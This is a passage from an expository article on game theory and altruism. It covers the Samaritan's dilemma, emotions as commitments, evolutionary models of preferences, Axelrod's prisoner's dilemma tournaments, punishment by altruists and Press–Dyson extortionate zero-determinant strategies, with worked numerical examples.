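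The recipient can do this because his idleness changes how much good her money does. Her gift of 5 gives him 20 units of welfare if he is idle but only 6 if he works. In the first example, by contrast, a dollar from the parent was worth a dollar to the child whatever he had done. Dijkstra shows that if the Samaritan can choose the size of her gift, she will give more the less the recipient earns, so he gains by working less than she would like.

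If the Samaritan could commit before the recipient decides whether to work, she would refuse to give. He would then work, and her payoff would be 6 instead of 5. Dijkstra finds that altruists can get the outcome they most want by moving first only if other people's actions have no marginal effect on anyone else. They can get it by moving last only if the others cannot change how much the altruist must give up to benefit them. The parent and the Samaritan are equally well known to be altruists, but the parent does better by leaving her decision open and the Samaritan by committing early.

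How much the Samaritan cares also matters. She gives to an idle recipient only if α is above a quarter, so a recipient who knows that α is lower will work. If α is between a quarter and five-eighths, she gives but wishes she could have committed to refusing. Above five-eighths, she would not want that commitment, because the gift costs her 5 and leaves the recipient 8 better off than if he had worked without it.

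Altruism may not be the whole explanation, however. *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* points out that Buchanan did not assume that the Samaritan was an altruist. It argues that explaining the dilemma also requires her displeasure at helping someone who does not return her goodwill. The table omits this displeasure. In the table, if she is going to give anyway, she would rather the recipient stayed idle, since she shares his preference for rest.

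Suppose instead that helping an idle recipient upsets her enough to cost her 3. She still gives, because that leaves her with 2 rather than 0, but her loss compared with the outcome in which he works rises from 1 to 4. If it upset her enough to cost more than 5, she would refuse. If the recipient knew this, he would work, and she would never feel the displeasure. According to an article in ProMarket, Buchanan thought that Samaritans needed "strategic courage" to avoid lasting harm from their own help. In this example, strong enough resentment would give her the same protection.

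### Emotions as guarantees

Robert Frank's *Passions within Reason* (1988) and a 1987 essay by Hirshleifer develop the idea that emotions can serve as commitments, by making a person want to carry out a threat or keep a promise when self-interest alone would not. If someone is known to lose his temper, others can expect him to retaliate even when it leaves him worse off, and if he is known to feel guilty about breaking his word, they can trust him to keep it.

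Schelling's kidnapper needs a believable promise of silence before he can release his prisoner, and guilt could provide it. Suppose the prisoner would gain 10 by informing on the kidnapper but lose 15 from the guilt of breaking his word. If the kidnapper knows this, he can safely let the prisoner go, but otherwise the guilt doesn't help the prisoner. Frank's argument therefore depends on other people being able to recognise the emotion, at least some of the time, and on selfish people finding it hard to fake.

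*Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2018) reviews research on whether such dispositions could survive competition. This research uses the *indirect evolutionary approach*, which assumes that people act rationally on whatever preferences they have. The preferences that spread are those whose holders gain the most money, food or offspring, rather than the most satisfaction. Using this approach, Werner Güth and Hartmut Kliemt found that trustworthiness can survive if others can observe it.

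Alger and Weibull also cite experiments in which people refuse unfair offers at a cost to themselves, make fair offers, and honour trust. These choices don't fit pure self-interest, but a selfish person may still make a fair offer if they expect the other side to refuse an unfair one. In that case the other side benefits from being known to care about fairness. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to vary what people know about their partners before making an offer.

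### Partners who respond

Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, a discussion paper whose final version appeared in 1998, found that the answer to the question in their title depends on how each person's best action changes with the other's. In their model, two people choose how much to do, x and y. With one of the constants set at 20, the first person earns

(20 − x)x + cxy,

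and the second earns the same with x and y exchanged. If c is positive, the work of each makes the other's more productive, as with two colleagues on a joint project. Each then wants to do more when the other does more, and economists call their actions *strategic complements*. If c is negative, they get in each other's way, like two boats fishing the same waters. Each then wants to do less when the other does more, and their actions are *strategic substitutes*.

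Setting the slope of a person's total payoff to zero gives the best reply:

x = 10 + c(1 + α)y/2.

When c = 2/3, the actions are complements. A selfish person's best reply is 10 + y/3, and two selfish partners each do 15 units of work and earn 225. An altruist with α = 0.5 has the best reply 10 + y/2. If her selfish partner knows this, she does 18 units and he does 16. She earns 228, which is 3 more than a selfish person would in her place. Her extra work would have lowered her earnings if he had still done 15, but it leads him to work more too, and she gains more from that than she loses.

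If he mistakes her for a selfish person, he chooses an action of only 15. She responds with 17.5 and earns 218.75. Changing c to −2/3 makes the actions substitutes and reverses the effect of being known as an altruist. The table below shows what a person earns with a selfish partner.

| | Complements (c = 2/3) | Substitutes (c = −2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish person | 225 | 56.25 |
| Altruist, hidden | 218.75 | 54.7 |
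| Altruist, known | 228 | 52 |

With substitutes, two selfish people each do 7.5. A known altruist holds back to 6 for her partner's sake, and he takes advantage by expanding to 8. She would have lost less if he hadn't known about her altruism. Extortion is more like this case than the other, because a target who is more willing to give in faces a larger demand.

Even with complements, the altruist's selfish partner earns more than she does, 256 to her 228. Her altruism still spreads, because she earns more than a selfish person would with the same partner. Once altruists are common, they mostly meet each other and earn about 267 each, so a selfish person, who earns 256 with an altruist, does worse than they do.

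The altruistic weight that survives in this model is c/(2 − c), which is one-half when c is 2/3 and minus one-quarter when c is −2/3. A negative weight means the person is spiteful and values the other's losses. Someone known to be spiteful to that degree does more than a selfish person would, his partner does less in response, and he earns 57 instead of 56.25. But when everyone is spiteful, each earns only about 53. Bester and Güth did not allow for spite in their model and concluded that selfishness survives with substitutes. Friedel Bolle and Alex Possajennikov corrected this in separate papers in 2000.

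Preferences that differ from plain self-interest also have an advantage in other models. Alger and Weibull discuss a more general model from *What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007), which covers almost every game and almost every way a person's preferences could depart from their material interests. Most of these departures are not altruistic, and Alger and Weibull give an example in which aggression is advantageous.

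In their example, two people contest a prize. If both fight, each gets −1. If one fights and the other yields, the fighter gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both yield, each gets 2. Two ordinary selfish players each fight two-thirds of the time and average two-thirds of a point. But a selfish player yields to someone who is known to always fight, because 0 is better than −1, and the fighter collects 4. Fighters therefore spread until they meet each other so often that they do no better than ordinary players. Their share of the population settles at 10 in 13, where both types average only about 0.15. People whose behavior can't be swayed benefit from being known for it, and the altruist who does well among complements is only one example.

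### When others cannot see preferences

When preferences are private and people meet at random in a large population, a rare altruist's partners treat her as they treat everyone else, so her altruism can only change her own behaviour. If the others already play an equilibrium of the material game, she cannot earn more by choosing differently. This is why the hidden altruists in the table lose money, with both complements and substitutes.

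Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) studied games with a finite number of actions, both when preferences are hidden and when everyone can see everyone else's. According to Alger and Weibull, the three found that when preferences are hidden, a population can be stable only if its members behave as selfish people would in equilibrium. When preferences are visible, only behaviour that gives the highest payoff when everyone adopts it can be stable.

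The prisoner's dilemma shows how being recognised as a cooperator can help. Suppose two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 4 while the cooperator gets nothing. A few newcomers join a population of defectors. They would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit one, but they dislike being exploited. If they can recognise each other, they cooperate among themselves and defect against everyone else. They get 1 from the defectors, as everyone does, and 2 from each other, so they spread. If they can't recognise each other, they have no safe way to start cooperating.

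These newcomers are selective, unlike Anil, a farmer in CORE Econ's economics textbook chapter *Social preferences*. Anil and his neighbour Bala each choose between a pesticide that harms the other's crops and a safer method. Each earns 3 if both use the safer method and 2 if both use the pesticide. If only one uses the pesticide, he earns 4 and the other earns 1. Anil cares enough about Bala to use the safer method whatever Bala does. If Bala is selfish, he uses the pesticide and Anil earns 1. Anil's altruism costs him money, but being known for it does not, because a selfish Bala would use the pesticide whoever his neighbour was.

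In practice, people can only sometimes read a partner's preferences. In the example with complements, the altruist gains 3 over a selfish person if her partner recognises her and loses 6.25 if he doesn't. Assuming she can tell whether he has recognised her, she comes out ahead on average if he does so more than about 68% of the time. With substitutes, she loses whether or not he recognises her.

### Altruists in a mixed population

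An altruist may accept a personal loss if others gain more, but altruists can make the whole population worse off. Hill, Brown and Paarporn (2024) call this *altruistic perversity* in *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games*. They study large populations in which some people are selfish and others choose whatever would raise average welfare at the margin, given what everyone else is doing.

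Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 21 each and two defectors get 20 each. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 22, and the cooperator gets 1. Someone who cooperates with a defector therefore gives up 19 to benefit him by 2. If a fraction u of the population cooperates, the average payoff is

18u² − 17u + 20.

Average welfare is 20 if nobody cooperates and 21 if everybody does, but it falls to about 16 when u, the share of people who cooperate, is 17/36 (about 47%). At that point one more cooperator would neither raise nor lower the average, so the altruists have no reason to change their behavior. The population can therefore be in equilibrium at the lowest possible average welfare, 20% below that of an entirely selfish population. Hill and colleagues prove that altruistic perversity can occur only if the graph of average welfare curves upward, as it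 does here, and only if there are enough altruists, which in this example means at least 17/36 of the population.

The equilibrium at 47% is unstable. If slightly more people cooperate, each altruist sees that further cooperation would help and joins in, and if slightly fewer do, the altruists stop cooperating. Milchtaich (2012), in *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, studies symmetric games in which everyone gives the same weight to the others' payoffs. Gradually raising that weight can lower everyone's payoff if the equilibrium is unstable, but not if it is stable.

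Milchtaich's reassurance does not extend to populations that mix altruists with selfish people. Suppose 60% of the population in Hill and colleagues' example are altruists, and all of them cooperate. The average payoff is 16.28. One more cooperator would raise it, so no altruist wants to stop, even after a small disturbance. But if all the altruists defected together, the average would be 20. Each altruist is right about the effect of her own choice, but they remain at the lower average because the selfish 40% will never cooperate.

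Hill and colleagues also give a prisoner's dilemma in which altruists can only help. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 2 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 6 and leaves the cooperator with 1. One-sided cooperation therefore raises the pair's total from 4 to 7. If three-quarters of the population are altruists, who all cooperate, the average payoff is 3.125, compared with 2 in an entirely selfish population. The altruists average 2.5, which is also more than 2, and the selfish quarter average 5.

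## Tit-for-tat and the altruist's difficulty in retaliating

The selfish players in Hill and colleagues' examples defect because their victims never get a chance to respond. If the same two people meet repeatedly, each can make future cooperation depend on how the other behaves now, so even selfish people can keep cooperating. An altruist has more trouble doing this because retaliating means harming someone whose welfare she values.

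### What future rounds are worth

Suppose two selfish people play the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and after each round they play another with probability δ. A payoff in the next round is then worth δ times the same payoff now, a payoff in the round after that is worth δ² times as much, and so on. Economists call δ the *discount factor* and also use it to represent impatience. A payoff of 3 in every round, starting now, is worth 3/(1 − δ).

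A player who uses *grim trigger* cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. Someone who defects against grim trigger gets 5 at once and at most 1 in each later round. He does at least as well by cooperating if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. Defecting gains him 2 now and loses him 2 in every later round, so the later rounds together must matter at least as much as the present one. The threat is credible, because once each player expects the other to defect forever, neither can do better than to defect as well.

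If both players know which round will be the last, the threat of retaliation stops working. They will defect in the last round because they have no future cooperation to lose. Since that defection will happen whatever they do earlier, they also have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and backward induction extends the argument to the first round.

*Tit-for-tat*, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move, punishes more mildly than grim trigger. A player who defects once against it and then goes back to cooperating gains 2 and loses 3 in the next round, so the strategy deters him only if δ is at least 2/3. Its threat is also less credible. When one of two tit-for-tat players defects, retaliation starts a feud in which they take turns getting 5 and 0. If δ is above 2/3, even a selfish victim would do better to overlook the defection and keep getting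 3.

Grim trigger illustrates a general result called the *folk theorem*, which Povey (2012) summarises in *The Socially Optimal Level of Altruism*. If players are patient enough, a subgame perfect equilibrium of the repeated game can support any outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on him. In this prisoner's dilemma, a player can always get at least 1 by defecting. Patient players can therefore sustain mutual cooperation, but they can also sustain a pattern where one always cooperates and the other defects every second time, for average payoffs of 1.5 and 4. Repetition makes cooperation possible, but it doesn't guarantee that people will cooperate or share the gains equally.

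### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod held a tournament to find out how to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma well. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) describes the design. Researchers who had studied the game submitted 14 computer programs. Each played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Axelrod ranked them by total points. Two programs that always cooperated would each score 600 points in a match, and two that always defected would each score 200.

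Anatol Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, which won with an average of 504 points per match. After Axelrod published his analysis, tit-for-tat also won his second tournament, which attracted 63 programs, some from readers of computer magazines. This time the entrants did not know how long a match would last. Axelrod set the chance of a match ending after any given move at 0.00346, which corresponds to a δ of more than 0.996, and drew five match lengths from the resulting distribution.

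Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's success to four properties. It is *nice*: it never defects first, so it avoids unnecessary conflict. It is *retaliatory*, which discourages others from continuing to defect. It is *forgiving*, so it cooperates again as soon as the other player does. It is also *clear*, so others can work out that they benefit from cooperating with it. Tit-for-tat can never outscore its opponent in a match, because it never defects more often than its opponent does. It won both tournaments because it helped produce matches in which both players scored well.

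Rapoport and colleagues show how much the first result depended on the format. Tit-for-tat would have come last if the programs had been ranked by number of wins, as competitors are in most sports, because it had none. They also divided the 15 programs into three groups of five in every possible way and sent the three group winners to a final. Tit-for-tat won 11% of these two-stage tournaments, while a program by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi won 30%. Nice programs as a group, however, won 99.7%.

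The original ranking of the nice programs depended largely on how well each did against two programs that were not nice. Against one of these, Downing, tit-for-tat scored 597 points and the third-placed entry only 158.

The second tournament's result has held up better. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) restored the surviving code of all 63 entries and replayed the tournament 25,000 times in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the replays. Otto Borufsen's entry, a more elaborate relative of tit-for-tat designed to escape feuds, won 31%, so Axelrod might have announced a different winner with other random numbers. Knight and colleagues also added newer strategies and found that the original field had especially favoured tit-for-tat.

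Glynatsi and Knight (2020) made the broadest comparison in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, running 45,686 tournaments with random selections from 195 strategies. In standard tournaments, tit-for-tat typically finished about a third of the way down the ranking. Researchers had trained most of the leading strategies against the same collection of opponents. When a match had more than about a 10% chance of ending after each round, strategies that mostly defected did best.

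An anniversary tournament in 2004 showed another way that a program's success depends on the other entrants. A team from Southampton University entered 60 programs that could recognise one another and worked together to raise the score of one of them. The team's programs took the top three places.

### Mistakes

Programs in Axelrod's tournaments never made a move by accident. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other retaliates, the first copies the retaliation, and they keep taking turns defecting, averaging 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A second mistake may restore cooperation or start a run of mutual defection. Over a long match with rare random mistakes, all four combinations of moves occur equally often, and the average falls to 2.25, the same as if both players chose their moves by tossing a coin.

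*Generous tit-for-tat* avoids long feuds by sometimes cooperating after a defection. If future rounds matter as much as the present one, a player using it can overlook up to one defection in three without making defection worthwhile. A player who defects once gains 2 points but loses 3 if the other retaliates, so defecting is worthwhile only when the chance of retaliation is below two-thirds. If two players both forgive at the one-in-three rate, a mistaken defection leads to an average of two retaliations before cooperation resumes.

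Another successor, *win-stay, lose-shift* (also called Pavlov), repeats its last move after a payoff of 3 or 5 and changes it after 0 or 1. If one of two such players defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. But against someone who always defects, the strategy cooperates every second round, so the defector averages 3, as much as he would get by cooperating. If the strategy defects by mistake against someone who always cooperates, it gets 5 and keeps defecting, because the other player never retaliates.

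Forgiveness was not always the best response to noise in Glynatsi and Knight's tournaments. When the chance of a move being reversed was below one-half, the top fifteen strategies included grim trigger, listed under another name, and a strategy that always defects. Many of these tournaments were very noisy, however, and when a quarter of all moves are accidents, a friendly move is weak evidence of the other player's intentions.

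### When the retaliator cares about the offender

An altruist has little trouble being nice or forgiving, but she finds it harder to retaliate. The table shows her total payoff, which is her own payoff plus α times her partner's, for three values of α, her altruistic weight.

| Moves | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| She defects, he cooperates | 5 | 5 | 5 |
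| She cooperates, he defects | 0 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

If her partner defects, she gets 5α by cooperating and 1 + α by defecting, so she prefers to cooperate when α is above 1/4. If he cooperates, she gets 3 + 3α by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so she prefers to cooperate when α is above 2/3. Above 2/3, she therefore cooperates whatever he does. Between 1/4 and 2/3, she cooperates with a defector but prefers to defect against a cooperator, because her cooperation raises the pair's combined payoff by 3 if he defects and by only 1 if he cooperates.

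Now suppose her partner is selfish. Two selfish players can deter each other by threatening to return to mutual defection, the single-round equilibrium, which gives each of them 1 instead of 3. But if her α is above 1/4, he defects and she cooperates in the single-round equilibrium, which gives him 5. Threatening to return to that equilibrium would not deter him, because he prefers it to mutual cooperation. She could threaten grim trigger instead, but carrying it out against a partner who keeps defecting would lower her utility by 4α − 1 in every round, so he has reason to doubt that she would.

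Bernheim and Stark's *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* (1988) argues that altruism does not always make groups or families better off. It says that altruists have difficulty enforcing agreements because they may be very unwilling to punish betrayals, and that others may see an altruist as a "softy". It also argues that an altruist may do undesirable things to discourage later exploitation, so that everyone ends up worse off.

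A little altruism on both sides can even do harm. In this invented example, each of two people can do the other a small favour, a large one or none. A small favour lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 6, while a large one lowers the giver's by 6 and raises the recipient's by 12. Let δ be 0.6, so that a loss repeated in every later round counts 1.5 times as much as the same loss now.

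Two selfish people would do each other no favours if they played only one round, so in repeated play each can threaten to stop doing favours altogether. Someone who withholds a large favour saves 6 once but then loses 6 in every later round, which is as bad as losing 9 now. They therefore keep exchanging large favours, and each gets 6 per round.

If each of them instead has an α of 0.2, they do small favours even in a single round, because 0.2 × 6 is more than 1. If either lets the other down, both go back to small favours, and each still gets 5. An altruist who switches from a large favour to a small one gains 3.8 in total payoff and loses only the equivalent of 1.8 from the punishment. They therefore stop doing large favours, and both end up with less than a selfish pair, because altruism has reduced the punishment for cheating by more than it has reduced the temptation.

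The problem goes away with more altruism. In this example, the threat to go back to small favours is enough again once α exceeds about 0.47, and above five-sixths the two do large favours without any threat. Povey (2018) reports in *The Limits to Altruism* that Bernheim and Stark proved that as altruism becomes perfect, the outcome of a repeated game comes arbitrarily close to the socially efficient one. Stark later observed that a society whose altruism grows gradually may therefore have to become worse off before it becomes better off.

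### Rewarding the person who punishes

The two mild altruists can remedy this by agreeing that after a betrayal neither does any favours for one round, and then both go back to large ones. If either does a favour during that round, the punishment starts again. Cheating still gains 3.8, but the cheater now loses a round of large favours, worth 7.2 × 0.6 = 4.32. Refusing even a small favour goes against the altruist's inclination, but giving in would gain her only 0.2 and delay the return to large favours, so she has a reason to punish. The economist Dilip Abreu, whom Povey quotes, described the most efficient punishments as combining "a grim present with a credibly rosy future."

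The same method can work in the prisoner's dilemma between an altruist with an α of 0.8 and a selfish partner. Suppose the rule is that whoever stops cooperating must cooperate in the next round while the other defects, and then both cooperate again. Anyone who breaks this rule, including by failing to punish, is treated as the next offender.

If the selfish partner defects, he gains 2 and then loses 3 in the next round, so the rule deters him if δ is at least 2/3. He accepts his punishment because he would gain 1 by resisting but lose 3 in the round after. The altruist would rather spare him, since mutual cooperation is worth 5.4 to her and punishing him is worth only 5. But if she spares him, he may defect against her in the next round, and she would get 4 instead of 5.4. She therefore punishes him as long as δ is above 2/7.

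The reply to Bernheim and Stark is sound within limits, but it depends on what the players expect. In another equilibrium, the selfish partner defects in every round and the altruist cooperates in every round. If he refuses to accept any punishment, each round in which she defects against him leaves her 2.2 worse off, and she may conclude that he will never change. The method also becomes harder to use as α rises. At a δ of 2/3, it works up to an α of about 0.92. A fully impartial altruist gains 1 by sparing the offender and loses only 1 in the next round as a result. Because she discounts the next round at least slightly, she always spares him.

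Povey finds a similar limit in a model where many people take turns. On an imaginary island, people finish their beers one at a time. Each can walk to the bin or throw the bottle into a neighbour's garden. Throwing it lowers the neighbour's payoff by 1 and raises the thrower's by some amount between 0 and 1. The islanders discourage littering by threatening to throw all later bottles into the offender's garden.

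More altruistic islanders are less tempted to litter, but they are also less willing to throw bottles at an offender, and an altruistic offender cares less whether the bottles land in his own garden or someone else's. If the savings are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an altruistic weight of about 0.42 requires the least patience to keep the island free of litter. However patient the islanders are, some littering returns if their weight is close enough to 1 but still below it, although enough extra patience would stop it at any given weight below 1.

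This result is compatible with Bernheim and Stark's theorem about near-perfect altruism, though the two seem to conflict. With a weight of 0.99 and no fear of punishment, people throw a bottle only when that saves them more than 0.99. Each bottle then does at most 0.01 more harm than good, so the outcome is very close to efficient, but not exactly efficient.

### Caring less about people who cheat

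So far the altruist has given her partner's welfare the same weight whatever he does. *Is altruism bad for cooperation?* (Hwang and Bowles, 2012) models people who contribute to a shared project and can then punish one another. The weight each person gives to another's welfare is a fixed amount of altruism plus an amount that depends on what the other contributed. Suppose the second part ranges from −0.6 for someone who contributes nothing to +0.6 for someone who contributes fully. If the fixed part is 0.2, a free rider's welfare has a weight of −0.4, and others will accept a loss to harm him. If the fixed part is 0.6, his welfare has a weight of 0 and nobody punishes him.

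In this example, a person must contribute half the maximum to avoid punishment when the fixed part of altruism is zero, but only a quarter when it is 0.3. Hwang and Bowles show that over some range of altruism, people contribute just enough to avoid punishment, so more altruism leads to smaller contributions. At higher levels of altruism, people contribute more than this minimum because they care about the others, and more altruism raises contributions again.

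Experiments give this some support. Hwang and Bowles cite a study in which American students who were one standard deviation more altruistic spent 0.13 standard deviations less on punishment. Among Russian adults, those who contributed more punished low contributors less. The first effect is small and both findings are correlations, but they are in the direction the theory predicts. Many cooperative people are still willing to retaliate. In another experiment that Hwang and Bowles cite, 60% of cooperators paid to punish defectors in a game played only once, although punishing could not change anyone's later behaviour or improve the punisher's position relative to the person punished.

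Someone who withdraws her concern from people who cheat can therefore use tit-for-tat about as well as a selfish person can. Withdrawing concern does not help when the threat is against somebody else. If Alice threatens to destroy Carol's savings, Bob can stop caring about Alice, but he still cares about Carol, who has done nothing wrong.

### A single threat against a third party

Suppose Alice demands $1,000 from Bob and has committed herself to destroying $10,000 of Carol's money if he refuses. Bob gives Carol's losses 0.3 times the weight of his own. Tit-for-tat begins by cooperating, which here seems to mean paying. If Bob treats the threat itself as a defection and refuses, he keeps $1,000, but Carol's loss is as bad for him as losing $3,000. He will never deal with Alice again, so he can't benefit from the refusal in later rounds.

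Bob also needs some way to hurt Alice. People in a continuing relationship can withhold their cooperation, but a kidnapper usually wants nothing from the target except the ransom. In the earlier example, Bob had a button that destroyed $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. Once Alice has harmed Carol, pressing the button gains him nothing, so a selfish Bob would not press it. If he gives Alice's money the same weight of 0.3 as Carol's, pressing it is as bad for him as losing $1,600. His threat to retaliate therefore needs a commitment, just as Alice's threat did.

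The harm also falls on Carol, who is outside the game that reciprocity regulates. In the prisoner's dilemma, the victim of a defection can respond, and by defecting in return he raises his own payoff from 0 to 1. Carol has no move to make, and nothing Bob does to Alice afterwards will restore Carol's savings. Retaliation can protect Carol only if Alice expects it before committing herself.

If Alice came back every month with a threat against a new hostage, Bob would have the same reason to refuse as any target who expects that giving in will bring more demands. If one refusal were enough to stop her for good, he would refuse whenever δ is above 2/3, even though Carol would lose everything.

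But repetition gives Alice a reason to persist as well, even without a commitment. If she expects that pressing the button once, at a cost of $500, will persuade Bob to pay $1,000 in every later month, pressing it is worthwhile whenever her δ is above 1/3. She can therefore have a reason to carry out her threat even when she is too impatient for tit-for-tat to deter her in the prisoner's dilemma.

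## Extortion within repeated cooperation

Alice's threat against Carol came from outside any cooperation between Alice and Bob. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, one player can also take an unfair share of the gains from cooperation itself, without announcing a threat or seizing a hostage. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) described how a player can do this using what they called *zero-determinant strategies*. These force a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run average scores, whatever the other player does. A player needs to remember only the last round to use one.

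An *extortionate strategy* is a zero-determinant strategy that guarantees its user a fixed multiple of the other player's gain over mutual defection. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual defection gives each player 1 per round. If Alice uses an extortionate strategy against Bob, then

Alice's score − 1 = χ × (Bob's score − 1).

The number χ (the Greek letter chi) is the extortion factor. When χ is 1, both players get the same score, and tit-for-tat is one of the strategies that enforce this. When χ is 3, Alice gains three points for every point Bob gains.

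### How the strategy works

Press and Dyson give an example with χ = 3, in which Alice's probability of cooperating depends on what both players did in the previous round. In the table, a player's "gain" is their payoff from that round minus 1. The last column is Alice's probability of cooperating next minus her last move, with cooperation counted as 1 and defection as 0.

| Last round | Alice's gain | Bob's gain | Alice's gain minus 3 × Bob's | Chance Alice cooperates next | Change from her last move |
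|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 11/13 | −4/26 |
| Alice cooperated, Bob defected | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1/2 | −13/26 |
| Alice defected, Bob cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each change in the last column is 1/26 of the number in the fourth column. Alice's chance of cooperating always lies between 0 and 1, so it can't keep rising or falling, and over a long match the changes must average out to zero. The numbers in the fourth column must then average zero too, which means Alice's average gain is three times Bob's.

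Press and Dyson's own proof uses determinants, numbers calculated from square tables of figures. They write any linear combination of the two scores as a fraction with a determinant on top. One column of that determinant depends only on Alice's strategy. If she chooses her probabilities so that this column matches the payoff column, the determinant is zero, and so is the combination of scores.

Neither argument depends on how Bob chooses his moves. The relation holds even if he remembers a thousand rounds or constantly changes his strategy. Alice could also use any positive fraction up to 1/13 in place of 1/26 when setting her probabilities. A smaller fraction only makes her change her behaviour less often.

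### Why a selfish partner gives in

Suppose Bob always cooperates. Alice switches to defecting after 2/13 of the rounds in which she cooperated, and switches back after 7/26 of the rounds in which she defected. In the long run she switches equally often in each direction, so she cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds. Bob gets 3 in those rounds and nothing in the other four, for an average of 21/11, or about 1.91. Alice gets 3 in those seven rounds and 5 in the other four, for an average of 41/11, or about 3.73.

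Bob can't do better. The extortion equation allows only three basic patterns of play and mixtures of them:

| Pattern | Bob's average | Alice's average |
|---|---|---|
| Bob always cooperates, and Alice cooperates in 7 rounds of 11 | 1.91 | 3.73 |
| One player cooperates and the other defects in every round, with Alice the cooperator in 7 rounds of 20 | 1.75 | 3.25 |
| Both always defect | 1 | 1 |

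If Bob only wants a high score, he should therefore cooperate in every round, although this gives Alice almost twice as much as him. Tit-for-tat would serve him badly, because it forces equal scores while Alice's strategy forces her gain to be three times his. Both can hold only if neither gains anything, so they end up defecting forever.

Alice can choose a larger χ. At χ = 5, a fully cooperative Bob gets 1.59 and she gets 3.94. As χ grows, her score approaches 4.33 and his falls towards 1, so he has less reason to cooperate. Press and Dyson simulated a Bob who knew nothing about Alice's strategy and made small changes that raised his own score. In every run at χ = 5, he ended up giving her the highest score her strategy allowed, though they did not prove that this always happens.

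If Bob realises that Alice might change her strategy, he can also defect, reducing both their payoffs, until she lowers χ. Press and Dyson compare this to the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Refusing may work if Alice is watching and willing to adjust. If she has fixed her strategy and "gone to lunch", as they put it, Bob lowers his own payoff and gains nothing by refusing. Her power over a partner who understands the game therefore depends on commitment, as it did with the button and the deposit.

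### Altruistic and fair-minded partners

If Bob gives Alice's payoff an altruistic weight of α, each point he gains is worth 1 + αχ to him, because it also brings Alice χ points. With α = 0.5 and χ = 3, that is 2.5. This gives him more reason to cooperate than a selfish partner has, but he would cooperate fully even if he were selfish, so his altruism doesn't increase Alice's payoff.

Alice can, however, exploit Bob more heavily by defecting in every round if she knows that his α is above 1/4. As the payoffs in the previous section showed, a partner with an α that high would rather cooperate with a defector than defect in return. Alice then gets 5 and Bob gets 0, which is worse for him than any extortionate strategy. Extortionate strategies are useful mainly against partners who need some reward for cooperating.

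Defecting in every round gives Alice 5 from an altruist with an α above 1/4 but only 1 from a selfish partner, while the strategy with χ = 3 gives her 3.73 from either. If she can't tell which partners are altruists, always defecting gives her more on average only when more than about 68% of them are altruists of this kind.

A partner who cares about fairness can limit how much Alice takes. Suppose Bob's payoff falls by β for every point by which Alice's score exceeds his. The difference between their scores is χ − 1 times his gain over mutual defection, so he prefers mutual defection if β(χ − 1) is greater than 1. At χ = 3, he refuses if β is above one-half. If β is 1, he cooperates only when χ is below 2. If Alice knows this, she will choose a χ just under 2, which gives her about 3.5 and him about 2.25. His dislike of unfairness then gets him a higher score than a selfish partner would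 get, because it makes his refusal credible, as a known bad temper would.

Fair-minded people can also protect selfish ones. Suppose Alice must choose one χ for all her partners because she can't tell which are selfish and which have a β of 1. With χ just under 2, all of them cooperate and she gains about 2.5 from each over mutual defection. With a larger χ, only the selfish partners cooperate, and she gains less than 3.33 from each of them. If at least a quarter of her partners are fair-minded, she does best to keep χ below 2.

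### Extortioners in a population

An extortioner never scores less than her partner, but she does badly against other extortioners. If Alice and Bob both use χ = 3, each one's gain must be three times the other's, so both gains must be zero. Adami and Hintze (2012) centred their reply, *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, on this problem. They asked whether such strategies are *evolutionarily stable*, meaning that if everyone uses one, a few newcomers with a different strategy can't spread. Extortion isn't stable for any finite χ, because someone who cooperates with extortioners earns more than the extortioners earn from each other.

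The table gives long-run scores against an extortioner with χ = 3. A player using the generous strategy, the reverse of extortion, falls three times as far short of 3 as the other player does. For example, the generous player could cooperate with probabilities 1, 1/4, 11/12 and 1/3 after the four outcomes, in the same order as before.

| Strategy | Score against the extortioner | Extortioner's score | Score against its own kind |
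|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1.91 | 3.73 | 3 |
| Generous | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In a population of extortioners and people who always cooperate, neither group eliminates the other. Extortioners do well when rare and badly when common, and their share settles at four-ninths.

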